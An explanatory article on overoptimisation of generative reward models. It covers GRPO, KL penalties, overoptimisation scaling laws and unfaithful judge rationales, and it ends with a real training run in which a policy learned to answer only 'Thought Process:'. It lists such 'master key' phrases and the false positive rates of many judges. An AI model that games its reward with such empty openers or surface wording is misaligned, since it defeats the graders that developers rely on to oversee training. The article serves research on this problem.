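# Overoptimisation of generative reward models that judge by unverified reasoning

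## Reward models, written rationales and overoptimisation

A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that assesses another language model's output by writing text, usually some reasons (the rationale) followed by a score or a choice between two answers (the verdict). Developers turn the verdict into a reward and use it to train the other model. In most training set-ups, developers check only the verdict against a known label, so the rationale can contain false statements, or have no effect on the verdict, without anyone noticing. A model that trains against the judge for long enough may learn to produce text that elicits favourable rationales. The judge's scores then rise while the answers fail to improve or get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

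### The training loop

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then train it further in stages known together as post-training. One of these is reinforcement learning, in which the model, called the policy, produces answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, describes a single round. A prompt comes from a dataset, the policy writes an answer, a reward model gives the whole answer one number, and an optimiser uses that number to adjust the policy's weights. In the standard form, the episode ends there and the next round begins with a new prompt. A run may repeat this over thousands or millions of batches.

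For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward by running unit tests on code or comparing the last line of a mathematical solution with the known result. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checkers need a known answer or an exact specification. Many of them also check only the end result and ignore the steps. Much of what people ask of a language model, such as a summary, a short story or advice about a job offer, has many good answers and no reference answer to compare them against. People can rank these answers, but they cannot rank every one that a policy writes during training, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons and train a model on them to replace the human judges.

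### Scalar models and judges

The scalar reward model is the older kind of stand-in. Its builders replace a language model's final layer, which assigns a probability to each possible next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then show it pairs of answers in which a person preferred one, and train it to give the preferred answer the higher number. Training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A, with score r_A, to answer B, with score r_B, is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores mean even odds, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. A scalar reward model gives no reasons for its scores and takes little compute to run.

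A generative reward model keeps the word-predicting layer and gives its judgment as text. In its simplest form, it takes a question with two answers and outputs "A" or "B", or it takes one answer and outputs "yes" or "no". A developer can use the probability of "yes" as a graded score.

Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench for a judge that writes its rationale before its verdict. The prompt tells the model to compare two responses, disregard their order and length, give a short explanation, and only then print the verdict in a fixed format. Because a language model generates each token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it, the rationale becomes part of the input for the verdict. This lets the judge work through a calculation before giving its verdict, which a scalar model cannot do. But the input also includes the policy's answer, so the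 answer's wording can influence both the rationale and the verdict.

Evidence on whether written reasons help is mixed. Liu and colleagues find that on reasoning tasks, generative models typically beat scalar ones built on the same base model, especially at picking the best of several candidate answers, though they usually respond more slowly. Lambert notes that generative models have tended to trail existing scalar ones on reward model benchmarks. Comparisons between judges that reason and judges that only answer are also complicated by other differences that often exist between the two. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), for example, compares answer-only judges trained to imitate labelled examples with reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning, so it does not claim that the reasoning itself has a causal effect.

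### GRPO and the KL penalty

Nearly every experiment with judges uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the company DeepSeek, introduced it. An earlier method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an extra model to estimate the expected reward, so that the optimiser can compare each result with that estimate. GRPO drops the extra model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the optimiser subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The optimiser applies the result, called the advantage, to every token of the answer.

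Suppose a judge that marks out of ten gives five answers the scores 5, 5, 5, 5 and 10. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2, so the first four answers each get an advantage of −0.5 and the last gets +2. Training then makes every token of the last answer more likely. If the judge gave the 10 because of a confident opening phrase, training reinforces that phrase as much as the content, because the advantages depend only on the scores. Scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2 would give the same advantages, so a slight bias in the judge can affect training as much as a large one when the answers in a group would otherwise score the same.

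The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has shifted from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. To estimate it, the training program takes an answer the policy has just written, computes the logarithm of its probability under the policy, subtracts the logarithm of its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and averages over many answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The developer then subtracts the divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the reward. If the policy gives a word a probability of 0.8 where the starting model gave it 0.1, the log-ratio is about 2.1 nats, and with β at 0.04 the penalty for that word is about 0.08 points of reward. The original form of GRPO puts the term in the training objective instead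 of the reward, with the same aim.

A larger β keeps the policy's text closer to what the starting model would have written, where a reward model is most likely to be reliable. According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still used some version of the penalty in 2026. How well it protects a judge against overoptimisation has to be measured experimentally.

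### Overoptimisation

A reward model is a proxy for a quality that nobody can measure directly at the scale of training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes overoptimisation as a loss of performance in a policy that is still earning higher rewards from its reward model. Unlike an overfitted model, which memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task, an overoptimised policy earns higher rewards on new prompts as well as old ones. Its performance falls because the reward model is an imperfect measure of the intended quality. Many such results come from reward hacking, in which a policy earns high reward by doing something other than the intended task.

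Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (October 2022). Tracking true quality throughout optimisation would have taken more human ratings than they could afford, so they replaced the human raters with a "gold" scalar reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers, labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score. Later work on judges uses the same setup, with a proxy judge supplying the training reward and a gold judge standing in for true quality.

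They optimised against the proxy using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO, which changes the policy's weights. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers from it and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence from the original policy is then log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. With both methods, the gold score first rose and later fell while the proxy score kept rising.

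Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each method, giving the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. They set the gold score to zero at the start. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak.

| Method | Fitted gold score | Position of peak | Height of peak | Back at starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | d = α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | d = α/β |
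| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | d = e^(α/β − 1) | β·e^(α/β − 1) | d = e^(α/β) |

The coefficients α and β take different values for the two methods, and this β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the decline counteracts that improvement. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. Choosing among more makes the result worse by the gold standard. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually, returning to its starting level at about 2.7 times the d of its peak, compared with twice for best-of-n. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

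The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, then used it to successfully predict results up to n = 60,000. β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger proxies could be optimised further before the gold score began to fall. A larger policy did not overoptimise more than a small one, although the researchers tried only two sizes. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they suspected this result might depend on their settings.

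Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores two points above average on the proxy is then, on average, one point above average in true quality. Selecting for higher proxy scores therefore still raises true quality, but only half as fast, so noise of this kind can explain slow improvement but not a decline. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to answers drifting outside the range of text on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They also suggested that a policy could actively manipulate its proxy, though they thought their own models were too weak to do this. They warned that their curves might no longer hold once policies became capable of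 it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, with half the error of a simple quadratic fit. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much a policy can improve with a given amount of preference data. In their theory, which their experiments support, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence K that the developer allows or the logarithm of the number of comparisons M. The useful K therefore grows only with log M, so ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 extra nats. The experiments used scalar proxies, with best-of-n sampling and a related reweighting of the policy's answers, so the law may not hold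 for judges that reason.

### A gold standard that is also a model

In all of these studies, the reference is also a model. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the 2024 study of direct methods used win rates judged by GPT-4. A falling gold score shows that the two models' scores have diverged. The larger model is probably more accurate, but it also makes errors.

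If a proxy and its gold standard share a blind spot, a policy can exploit it while both scores rise. The appendix of Gao and colleagues gives an example using a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With n = 10, the proxy's top choice was "A sponge", the right answer, which got a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. This fall in the gold score is the overoptimisation that the curves describe. But with n = 30,000, the top choice was a sentence about potholes, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Scores on single questions are noisy, and the curves average over many. Still, a gold model that scores the pothole answer above the correct one would also reward a policy that had learned to produce such answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their design leaves out any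 mismatch between the gold labels and what people want, and that reward models may share errors.

A reward model's static accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match the labels on a fixed set of answers, is also an unreliable guide to what happens in training. Kim and colleagues examined 14 reward models on mathematics problems, where the correctness of the final answer can serve as the reference in place of a gold model. They measured how far each proxy's curve departed from the true one and which kinds of accuracy test predicted the departure. A test that paired correct human solutions with wrong ones from an early version of GPT-4 accounted for only 1 to 3% of the variation. A test that compared three correct solutions with three wrong ones, all drawn at random from many models, accounted for 84 to 94%. One flaw in the first test was that the human solutions were short and GPT-4's were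 long, so a reward model could score well just by preferring short solutions.

### Sound reasons and faithful reasons

A written rationale could let a reader check whether the judge relied on length or on the mathematics, but only if the rationale is both sound and faithful. It is sound if its stated reasons are true and support the verdict, and faithful if those reasons are what produced the verdict inside the model.

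Suppose a judge compares two answers to the question "Is 91 a prime number?" Answer A is "No, because 91 is 7 times 13", and answer B is "Yes". The judge writes that A is better because 91 ends in 1 and no number ending in 1 is prime. The verdict is correct and matches the label, but the reason is false, since 11 and 31 are prime. Spurious correctness means reaching a correct verdict with a rationale that misses the real reason. If the judge does apply its false rule, it will reward a policy for saying that 31 is not prime.

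Suppose instead that the judge writes that A is better because 7 times 13 is 91. This rationale is sound, but it is unfaithful if the judge in fact chose A because A was longer or came first. We therefore cannot predict how the judge will treat the next pair just by checking that the rationale is correct.

Soundness is hard to check because datasets record which answer people preferred but seldom why. An expert could assess any one rationale, but a training run produces far too many for experts to read. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a flawed proxy may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. Likewise, when developers grade a judge by its verdict alone, the sound rationale about 91 and the false one earn equal credit.

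An answer key would not show whether a rationale is faithful, because that depends on what happened inside the model and the text does not settle it, so researchers have to intervene. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes keeping the judged texts fixed, changing a cue that should not matter, and checking whether the verdict or the explanation changes. *The Silent Judge* (2025) ran a test of this kind by attaching labels to the answers, for instance dating one to 2025 and another to 1950. The judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, consistently favoured the answer with the newer date, and none of their written justifications mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) ran a wider test and found that judges occasionally acknowledged the cue when comparing answers to factual questions. With creative writing, their verdicts shifted a great deal and they hardly ever acknowledged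 the cue.

The tests used general-purpose models, now superseded, that were instructed to judge, and nobody trained a policy against them. The tests also don't show how much the stated reasons contributed to the verdicts alongside the hidden cue. They do show that a rationale can omit something that changed the verdict, and that this usually happened with the cues tested.

Someone watching a training run can spot the judge's weakness when its rationale is unsound but faithful. If they read that numbers ending in 1 are never prime, they can predict which false answers the judge will reward. When the rationale is sound but unfaithful, the transcript looks fine even though the judge is rewarding the policy for length.

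## How judges are trained on rationales that no one checks

A developer needs thousands of example rationales to train a judge that gives reasons, but the usual datasets contain little besides labels. Developers have mostly had language models write the rationales and used the labels to decide which ones to keep.

Two early papers developed ways to train judges that write rationales. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) trained judges to mark solutions to mathematics problems as right or wrong. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained judges to choose the better of two answers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* cites both papers for replacing a scalar output with written verdicts and rationales.

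### Writing rationales and filtering them

For two simple tasks, sorting words and joining their last letters, Zhang and colleagues could write a program that produced a correct check of every step. They had no such program for school maths word problems, so they used Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, to write the checks. In the basic procedure, the developer gives the model a problem and a proposed solution and asks it to verify the solution step by step, ending with "yes" or "no". The developer already knows whether the final answer is right and keeps only the rationales whose verdict agrees with that knowledge. A smaller model then learns to reproduce these rationales and their verdicts by ordinary next-word prediction.

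Zhang and colleagues warned that rationales filtered for correct verdicts are often still poor, because a model that guesses gives the right verdict half the time. They therefore gave Gemini a reference solution to compare with the one it was checking, which makes errors easier to locate. They still filtered the rationales by verdict, and they left the reference solution out of the judge's training input because a judge in use would not have one.

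This kind of guidance made the judge more accurate. When choosing the best of several candidate solutions, a 7-billion-parameter judge picked a correct one for 91.7% of problems if trained on guided rationales, compared with 87.8% if trained on unguided ones. Training on several rationales per solution also helped, perhaps because the judge was then less likely to absorb the errors in any single one. These comparisons measure how the rationales affected accuracy, so they don't show what share of either set was sound. The reference solutions did not guarantee sound rationales, since any model-written solution with the right final answer could serve as a reference.

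Mahan and colleagues borrowed the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) method to train their judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model compares two answers in writing, and the developer keeps the rationales whose verdict matches the recorded preference. The model trains on those, writes a new batch, and the cycle repeats. Filtering this way excludes comparisons that the model always gets wrong. STaR's remedy, known as rationalisation, is to tell the model which answer won and ask for reasons that support that verdict.

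Rationalisation gives the writer much less to work with than a reference solution does, because the label contains only the conclusion, while the reference contains mathematics that the writer can compare line by line. A capable model can write a fluent case for whichever answer it is told won. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, decided against a component that would have written rationales with the label in view, because it would have been expensive and they thought it might invent a justification for whatever label it received.

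Mahan and colleagues trained a judge with rationalisation, and it did well on comparisons like those in its training data. But it did worse than the untrained Llama model on RewardBench, a public benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning. They suspected that the rationales were too different from what the model would have written itself. Unsound justifications could have produced the same pattern, and we cannot tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

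The remaining option is distillation, in which a stronger model writes the rationales and the judge learns to imitate them. A judge trained on GPT-4's rationales matched 62.9% of the recorded preferences after one round, against 68.6% for a judge trained on its own. Two more rounds on self-written rationales raised the first judge's score to 71.7%. Another judge started from the rationales of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and its RewardBench accuracy fell from 77.1% to 63.4% over the same three rounds. Its accuracy on familiar data barely changed, from 70.5% to 69.6%, so that measure alone would not have revealed the decline.

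### What the first judges achieved

When Zhang and colleagues used their judge to choose among 16 Gemini 1.0 Pro solutions to each school mathematics problem, the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. The training also carried over to harder competition problems, where the share rose from 28% to 44.6%.

Mahan and colleagues got no improvement from the simplest method, keeping only the rationales that reached the recorded choice and training the model to imitate them. The resulting judge agreed with 67.4% of recorded preferences, while the untrained model agreed with 67.8%. The judge did improve when they also used the failed rationales, through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make one more likely and the other less so. Each pair contained a rationale that reached the recorded choice and one that reached the opposite choice. This judge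 scored 73.9% on data similar to its training data, about the same as scalar models, and 81.9% on RewardBench, where a judge trained to answer without reasons scored 78.9%. When they trained on mathematics, code and logic instead, the gap on RewardBench's reasoning questions was much larger, at 87.2% to 70.8%.

In a published example meant to show the improvement from training, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark", and answer B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained model prefers B for its extra detail. The trained judge correctly picks A because the user asked for two, but earlier in the same rationale it faults A for lacking depth and for mentioning only two examples. The last criticism contradicts the request, yet a filter that checks only the verdict would keep the whole rationale as a good example.

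### How much a filter can remove

In an illustration with invented numbers, a model writes 1,000 rationales, of which 600 are sound and 400 unsound. The sound ones lead to the right verdict 90% of the time. The unsound ones do so 60% of the time, because bad reasoning often reaches the better answer by chance. A filter that keeps only rationales with the right verdict retains 540 sound ones and 240 unsound ones. Of the 780 rationales in the training set, 31% are unsound, compared with 40% before filtering.

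The filter cleans the training set only to the extent that sound reasons lead to the right verdict more often than unsound ones. Rationalisation almost eliminates this difference, because a writer that has seen the label nearly always ends with the right verdict. The filter then keeps nearly all 1,000 texts, and if the mix of reasons is otherwise the same, 40% of the training set is unsound. Researchers have since measured how often real judges reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons.

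### Rewarding the verdict

In 2025, several groups began training the judge itself as a policy, using reinforcement learning. The judge writes several rationales for the same comparison, each ending in a verdict, and GRPO reinforces the successful attempts. Most groups used verdict-only training, which rewards a correct verdict regardless of the rationale's quality.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses the simplest form of this training. It starts with models that already write long chains of reasoning, shows them about 420,000 pairs of answers, and gives a reward of +1 for choosing the labelled answer and −1 for choosing the other. It supplies no example rationales. To describe what the judge learned, the paper counts phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" as signs of self-checking, whether or not the second thought is correct. These signs appear in 63% of the judge's responses, up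 from 53% for the starting model.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta, 2025) dealt with the shortage of labels by building pairs whose better answer was known in advance. For open-ended requests, the worse answer came from having a model distort the request and answer the distorted version. For mathematics, it was a solution with the wrong result. *J1* also addressed position bias, the tendency of a judge to change its verdict when the two answers swap places, by rewarding the judge only when it chose correctly in both orders. This corrects one unsound habit that shows up in the verdicts, but it does nothing about a preference for length, because a judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict in both orders.

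Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, used distillation before reinforcement learning. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write rationales for nearly 9,000 comparisons. About a quarter reached the wrong answer, mostly on the harder chat questions, so they gave OpenAI's o3 each failed rationale with the correct answer and had it write a new one. Roughly 2,000 of the training rationales were therefore written to support an answer o3 had already been given, mostly on questions with no solution to check against. The reinforcement learning stage then used 64,000 comparisons and again gave a reward of +1 or −1 based only on the verdict.

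One judge first classifies the task. For mathematics or code, it solves the problem itself before comparing the answers. For chat, it writes a weighted list of criteria and applies them. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 81.2% across three benchmarks, compared with 77.4% for the same base model trained to give only the verdict.

Chen and colleagues show their judge comparing two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease as evidence that it attends to content. A judge trained by reinforcement learning without the distillation stage praised answer A for being comprehensive and clearly organised. The full system prioritised accuracy and chose B because some of the items in A, including vision loss, were supposedly not typical of the disease. Accuracy is a better kind of reason, but the claim about vision loss is medically doubtful, since sickled cells can block the small vessels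 of the retina and vision problems are a recognised complication. The verdict matched the label, so training would have reinforced this claim along with the rest of the rationale.

In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the reasoning model QwQ-32B judge each comparison ten times and kept the longest rationale whose verdict matched the label. A rationale could therefore enter the training set even if the other nine attempts chose the other answer. Training on the longest rationales produced more accurate judges than training on the shortest. A later reinforcement learning stage that rewarded only accuracy made the rationales shorter again, while accuracy on most benchmarks rose or held steady.

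Hong and colleagues also had a rare dataset with rationales written by people. A judge trained on these rationales scored 81.0% on comparisons from the same dataset, and one trained on explanations written by QwQ-32B scored 76.1%. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can spot small errors and ignore style, they scored about the same, at 67.8% and 67.5%. The human rationales are presumably sounder, but training on them gave the judge almost no advantage in accuracy on new material.

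### What verdict-only training selects for

Training on verdicts alone somewhat favours sound reasoning. With the invented success rates from before and a reward of +1 or −1, a sound rationale earns 0.8 on average and an unsound one 0.2. This advantage lasts only while sound reasoning predicts the labels better than the alternatives do. If a superficial cue picks the labelled answer 95% of the time, a rationale built on that cue earns 0.9 on average, and training favours it over sound reasoning.

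Cues that strong occur in real data. Chen and colleagues found that in about 30% of a popular preference dataset, the rejected answers consistently contained a formatting marker that the accepted ones lacked. A judge could have got these comparisons right by looking for the marker, whatever it wrote as the rationale. They removed that part of the data, which eliminated the cue they had noticed.

The judge might also reach its verdict without using the rationale. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether a reward for correct answers makes a model depend on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model answer, and measured how far the probability of its final answer differed from the probability after the full reasoning. If the difference is always small, the model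 had settled on its answer before it started to write. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 reasoning tasks, this dependence fell on 19 of them. In a second test, they deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, to check whether it inferred the same answer with and without the original question. On 17 tasks, the reasoning became less sufficient by this measure.

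The tasks were puzzles and calculations, and the models were small and were not judges. On tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, the reasoning also reliably became more important. The trouble arose mostly on tasks the model could do without reasoning, where training it to answer directly worked about as well. Results in *Reward Reasoning Model* hint that much judging is like this. The paper compares its reasoning judge with a second judge trained on the same data to give verdicts without reasons. The reasoning judge scored 91.2% on RewardBench, and the second judge scored 90.4%. The reasoning judge was well ahead on mathematics and code, at 98.3% to 90.9%, but behind on difficult chat comparisons, at 81.1% to 85.1%. A rationale that adds nothing to accuracy on chat may still influence the verdict, but a reward for accuracy does not encourage this.

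Yu and colleagues were able to fix the problem in their setting. Training the model to imitate a small set of good reasoning examples before reinforcement learning helped, and so did adding their two measures to the reward, without changing accuracy. Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is true.

### Why researchers expected judges to resist hacking

Despite these gaps, there were serious reasons to think judges would be harder to exploit than scalar models. Hong and colleagues argued that scalar models overfit to patterns in their training data, which leaves them open to reward hacking, while a judge that writes text keeps using the general knowledge of its underlying language model. The judge should therefore need less data and handle unfamiliar answers better. Benchmarks supported the prediction about unfamiliar answers. On RM-Bench, their judge scored 75%, while a scalar model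 with the same base model and training data scored 68%.

Reasoning also lets a judge find errors that a scalar model misses. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both. The proposed solution reads smoothly but prices the pair at $8 instead of $16. A scalar model gave it a 0.999 chance of being correct, while the judge calculated the price and gave it 0.0015. It would seem much harder for a policy to get a wrong solution past the judge than past the scalar model. Zhang and colleagues also averaged the judge's score over 32 rationales for the same solution, so that a mistake in one would have little effect.

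There was also some evidence from actual training. *Reward Reasoning Model* trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on questions without using any answer key. The policy wrote eight responses to each question, the judge compared them in pairs, and the results became the reward. Accuracy rose steadily throughout the run on two separate sets of questions that do have answer keys. This is better evidence than a gold score from another model, but it covers questions with definite answers, where a judge can often work out the answer itself.

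Hong and colleagues' own policy results, on open-ended requests, are harder to interpret. According to GPT-4, a policy trained with one version of their judge beat a standard opponent 47% of the time, compared with 33% for a policy trained with a scalar model. The first policy's answers were also 23% longer, and after a correction for length the figures were 31.6% and 27.5%. Judges with much shorter rationales did just as well as theirs. Oddly, that version of their judge also divided each preference by the length of the rationale, on the theory that long deliberation means the choice was close. A policy trained against it therefore gains most from wins that the judge explains briefly, whatever the explanation is.

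Nearly all of the evidence for these judges was their accuracy on fixed benchmarks. The benchmark answers were new to the judges, but none had been produced by training against those judges, whereas a policy in training produces such answers. Mahan and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, listing both reward hacking and incorrect rationales as topics for future work, though they thought their results on unfamiliar data were promising for resistance to reward hacking.

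By 2026, even the advantage in accuracy looked less secure. Lee and colleagues trained several kinds of reward model on one 4-billion-parameter base and measured how well each ranked held-out answers from the same sources as the training data, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The judge that wrote its scores as text averaged 0.61, while a plain scalar model averaged 0.72. A scalar model that was given a written rationale before scoring did best, at 0.76. Lee and colleagues trained the rationale-writing model to make the scalar model as confident as possible of the labelled ranking, so here too the label was the only check on the rationales.

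### What the policy earns

A judge can give different rationales for the same solution. Zhang and colleagues print an algebra example in which the proposed solution gets the equation of a line wrong. The rationale they show finds the mistake and ends in "no", but the average score over all the sampled rationales was 0.438. That is what 14 approvals out of 32 would give, which suggests that nearly half of the rationales accepted the wrong solution.

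The policy's expected reward for an answer y is therefore a sum over the rationales z that the judge might write:

expected reward = Σ_z P(z | y) × P(favourable verdict | z, y)

In each term of the sum, the first factor is the chance that the judge writes rationale z after reading the answer, and the second is the chance that it then approves the answer. Zhang and colleagues' average over 32 rationales estimates this sum. Lee and colleagues start from a sum of the same form but replace approval with the labelled ranking. They could not optimise it directly, so they trained their system on a lower bound, which averages the logarithm of the second factor over the rationales.

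The answer y appears in both factors, so a policy can raise its reward in two ways. It can write answers that the judge approves more often under a given line of reasoning, which usually means better answers. It can also write answers that lead the judge to a more favourable line of reasoning.

A second illustration, again with invented numbers, compares the two. Suppose each of the judge's rationales is either a content check, which works through the substance of the answer, or a surface check, which looks at tone, structure and apparent thoroughness. A mediocre answer passes 20% of content checks and 90% of surface checks, and with ordinary wording the judge makes a surface check 30% of the time.

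| Answer | Share of surface checks | Content checks passed | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 30% | 20% | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41 |
| Improved content | 30% | 50% | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62 |
| Changed wording | 90% | 20% | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.83 |
| Both changes | 90% | 50% | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.86 |

Changing the wording raises the reward by 0.42, twice as much as improving the content does (0.21). To reach a reward of 0.83 through content alone, the answer would have to pass 80% of the content checks. The wording is probably also easier to find, since one confident opening can work for thousands of prompts, while content has to be improved separately for each. Once the policy has adopted the wording, the same improvement in content adds only 0.03, which leaves almost no incentive to write better answers.

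This can happen without the policy seeing a rationale or representing the judge. GRPO reinforces whichever answers in a group scored highest, and answers that happened to prompt surface checks will be among them. Averaging over more rationales does not help, because it removes random variation from individual scores. The mediocre answer with the changed wording then gets close to 0.83 every time, and training responds to the difference sooner.

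## A policy that learned to answer with the word "Solution"

In the last illustration, a policy got more reward by changing its wording than by improving its content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a real training run in which the policy dropped the content altogether and kept only the wording. The judge had a reference answer for every question, so it only had to decide whether two answers matched. This is much easier than assessing an essay, and many developers had assumed judges could do it reliably.

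### The collapsed run

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model from the same family. For each of 30,000 questions, the judge received the question, the policy's response and the reference answer. It output YES if the response reached the reference answer and NO otherwise, and only a YES earned a reward. The optimiser was REINFORCE, which is older and simpler than GRPO and, like GRPO, makes high-scoring responses more likely.

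During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting model surged. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. In 94% of cases its whole response was "Thought Process:", and in another 3% it was "Let's solve this problem step by step." Other empty openers, such as "Solution", also earned rewards. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct, although it is clear even without a gold judge that the policy had stopped answering questions.

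The run included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. If the starting model would have given the bare opener as its whole response once in a million times, giving it every time produces a KL divergence of about 14 nats. The penalty is then about 0.14 points of reward, while each approval adds a full point. Zhao and colleagues also rescaled the rewards, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the penalty was too weak to stop the policy. The exploit was probably also easy to find, because many ordinary solutions begin with a phrase like "Thought process:" and the policy only had to stop there.

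The judge output only YES or NO, so we cannot blame the collapse on unsound reasoning in a written rationale. The collapse therefore shows a weakness of generative judges in general. Zhao and colleagues later examined whether a written rationale would have prevented it.

### Ten empty responses

"One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge" tested ten responses with no content, which it calls "master keys". Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Each served as the entire response to about 18,000 questions from five benchmarks, two covering general subjects and three covering mathematics. The false positive rate is the share of questions on which the judge approved the master key.

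| Judge | Average rate | Worst rate | "Thought process:" on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 24.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 23.8% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 55.2% |
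| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 10.8% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.3% |

The worst rate is the highest rate for any single response on any single benchmark. MATH is a set of school competition problems. Other groups had fine-tuned Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM to check answers. The rest are general-purpose models, all now superseded.

A judge's errors could depend heavily on the exact phrase and the subject. Claude 4 Sonnet approved a blank space on 58% of MATH problems but on none of the questions in one of the general sets. General-Verifier, which reasons before its verdict, approved "Thought process:" on 87% of problems from the AIME, a hard American competition, but "Solution" on only 0.1% of them, so a developer who tried only "Solution" would have thought this judge safe. Blocking known phrases would not help much, because similar phrases can also work. Zhao and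 colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for wording similar to their own, and one of the phrases they found, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on half of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

Judges with high accuracy on a static benchmark could still have high false positive rates. On VerifyBench, a public test of judges that are given a reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B scored 94.3% and GPT-4o scored 94.2%, but their average false positive rates were 67% and 15%.

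The false positive rate varied unevenly with the judge's size. Among seven Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with half a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, but its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed with GPT-4o's only slightly more often than chance. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and climbed again at 32 and 72 billion. The mid-sized models therefore best combined accuracy with resistance to false positives.

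### Adding reasoning and removing the question

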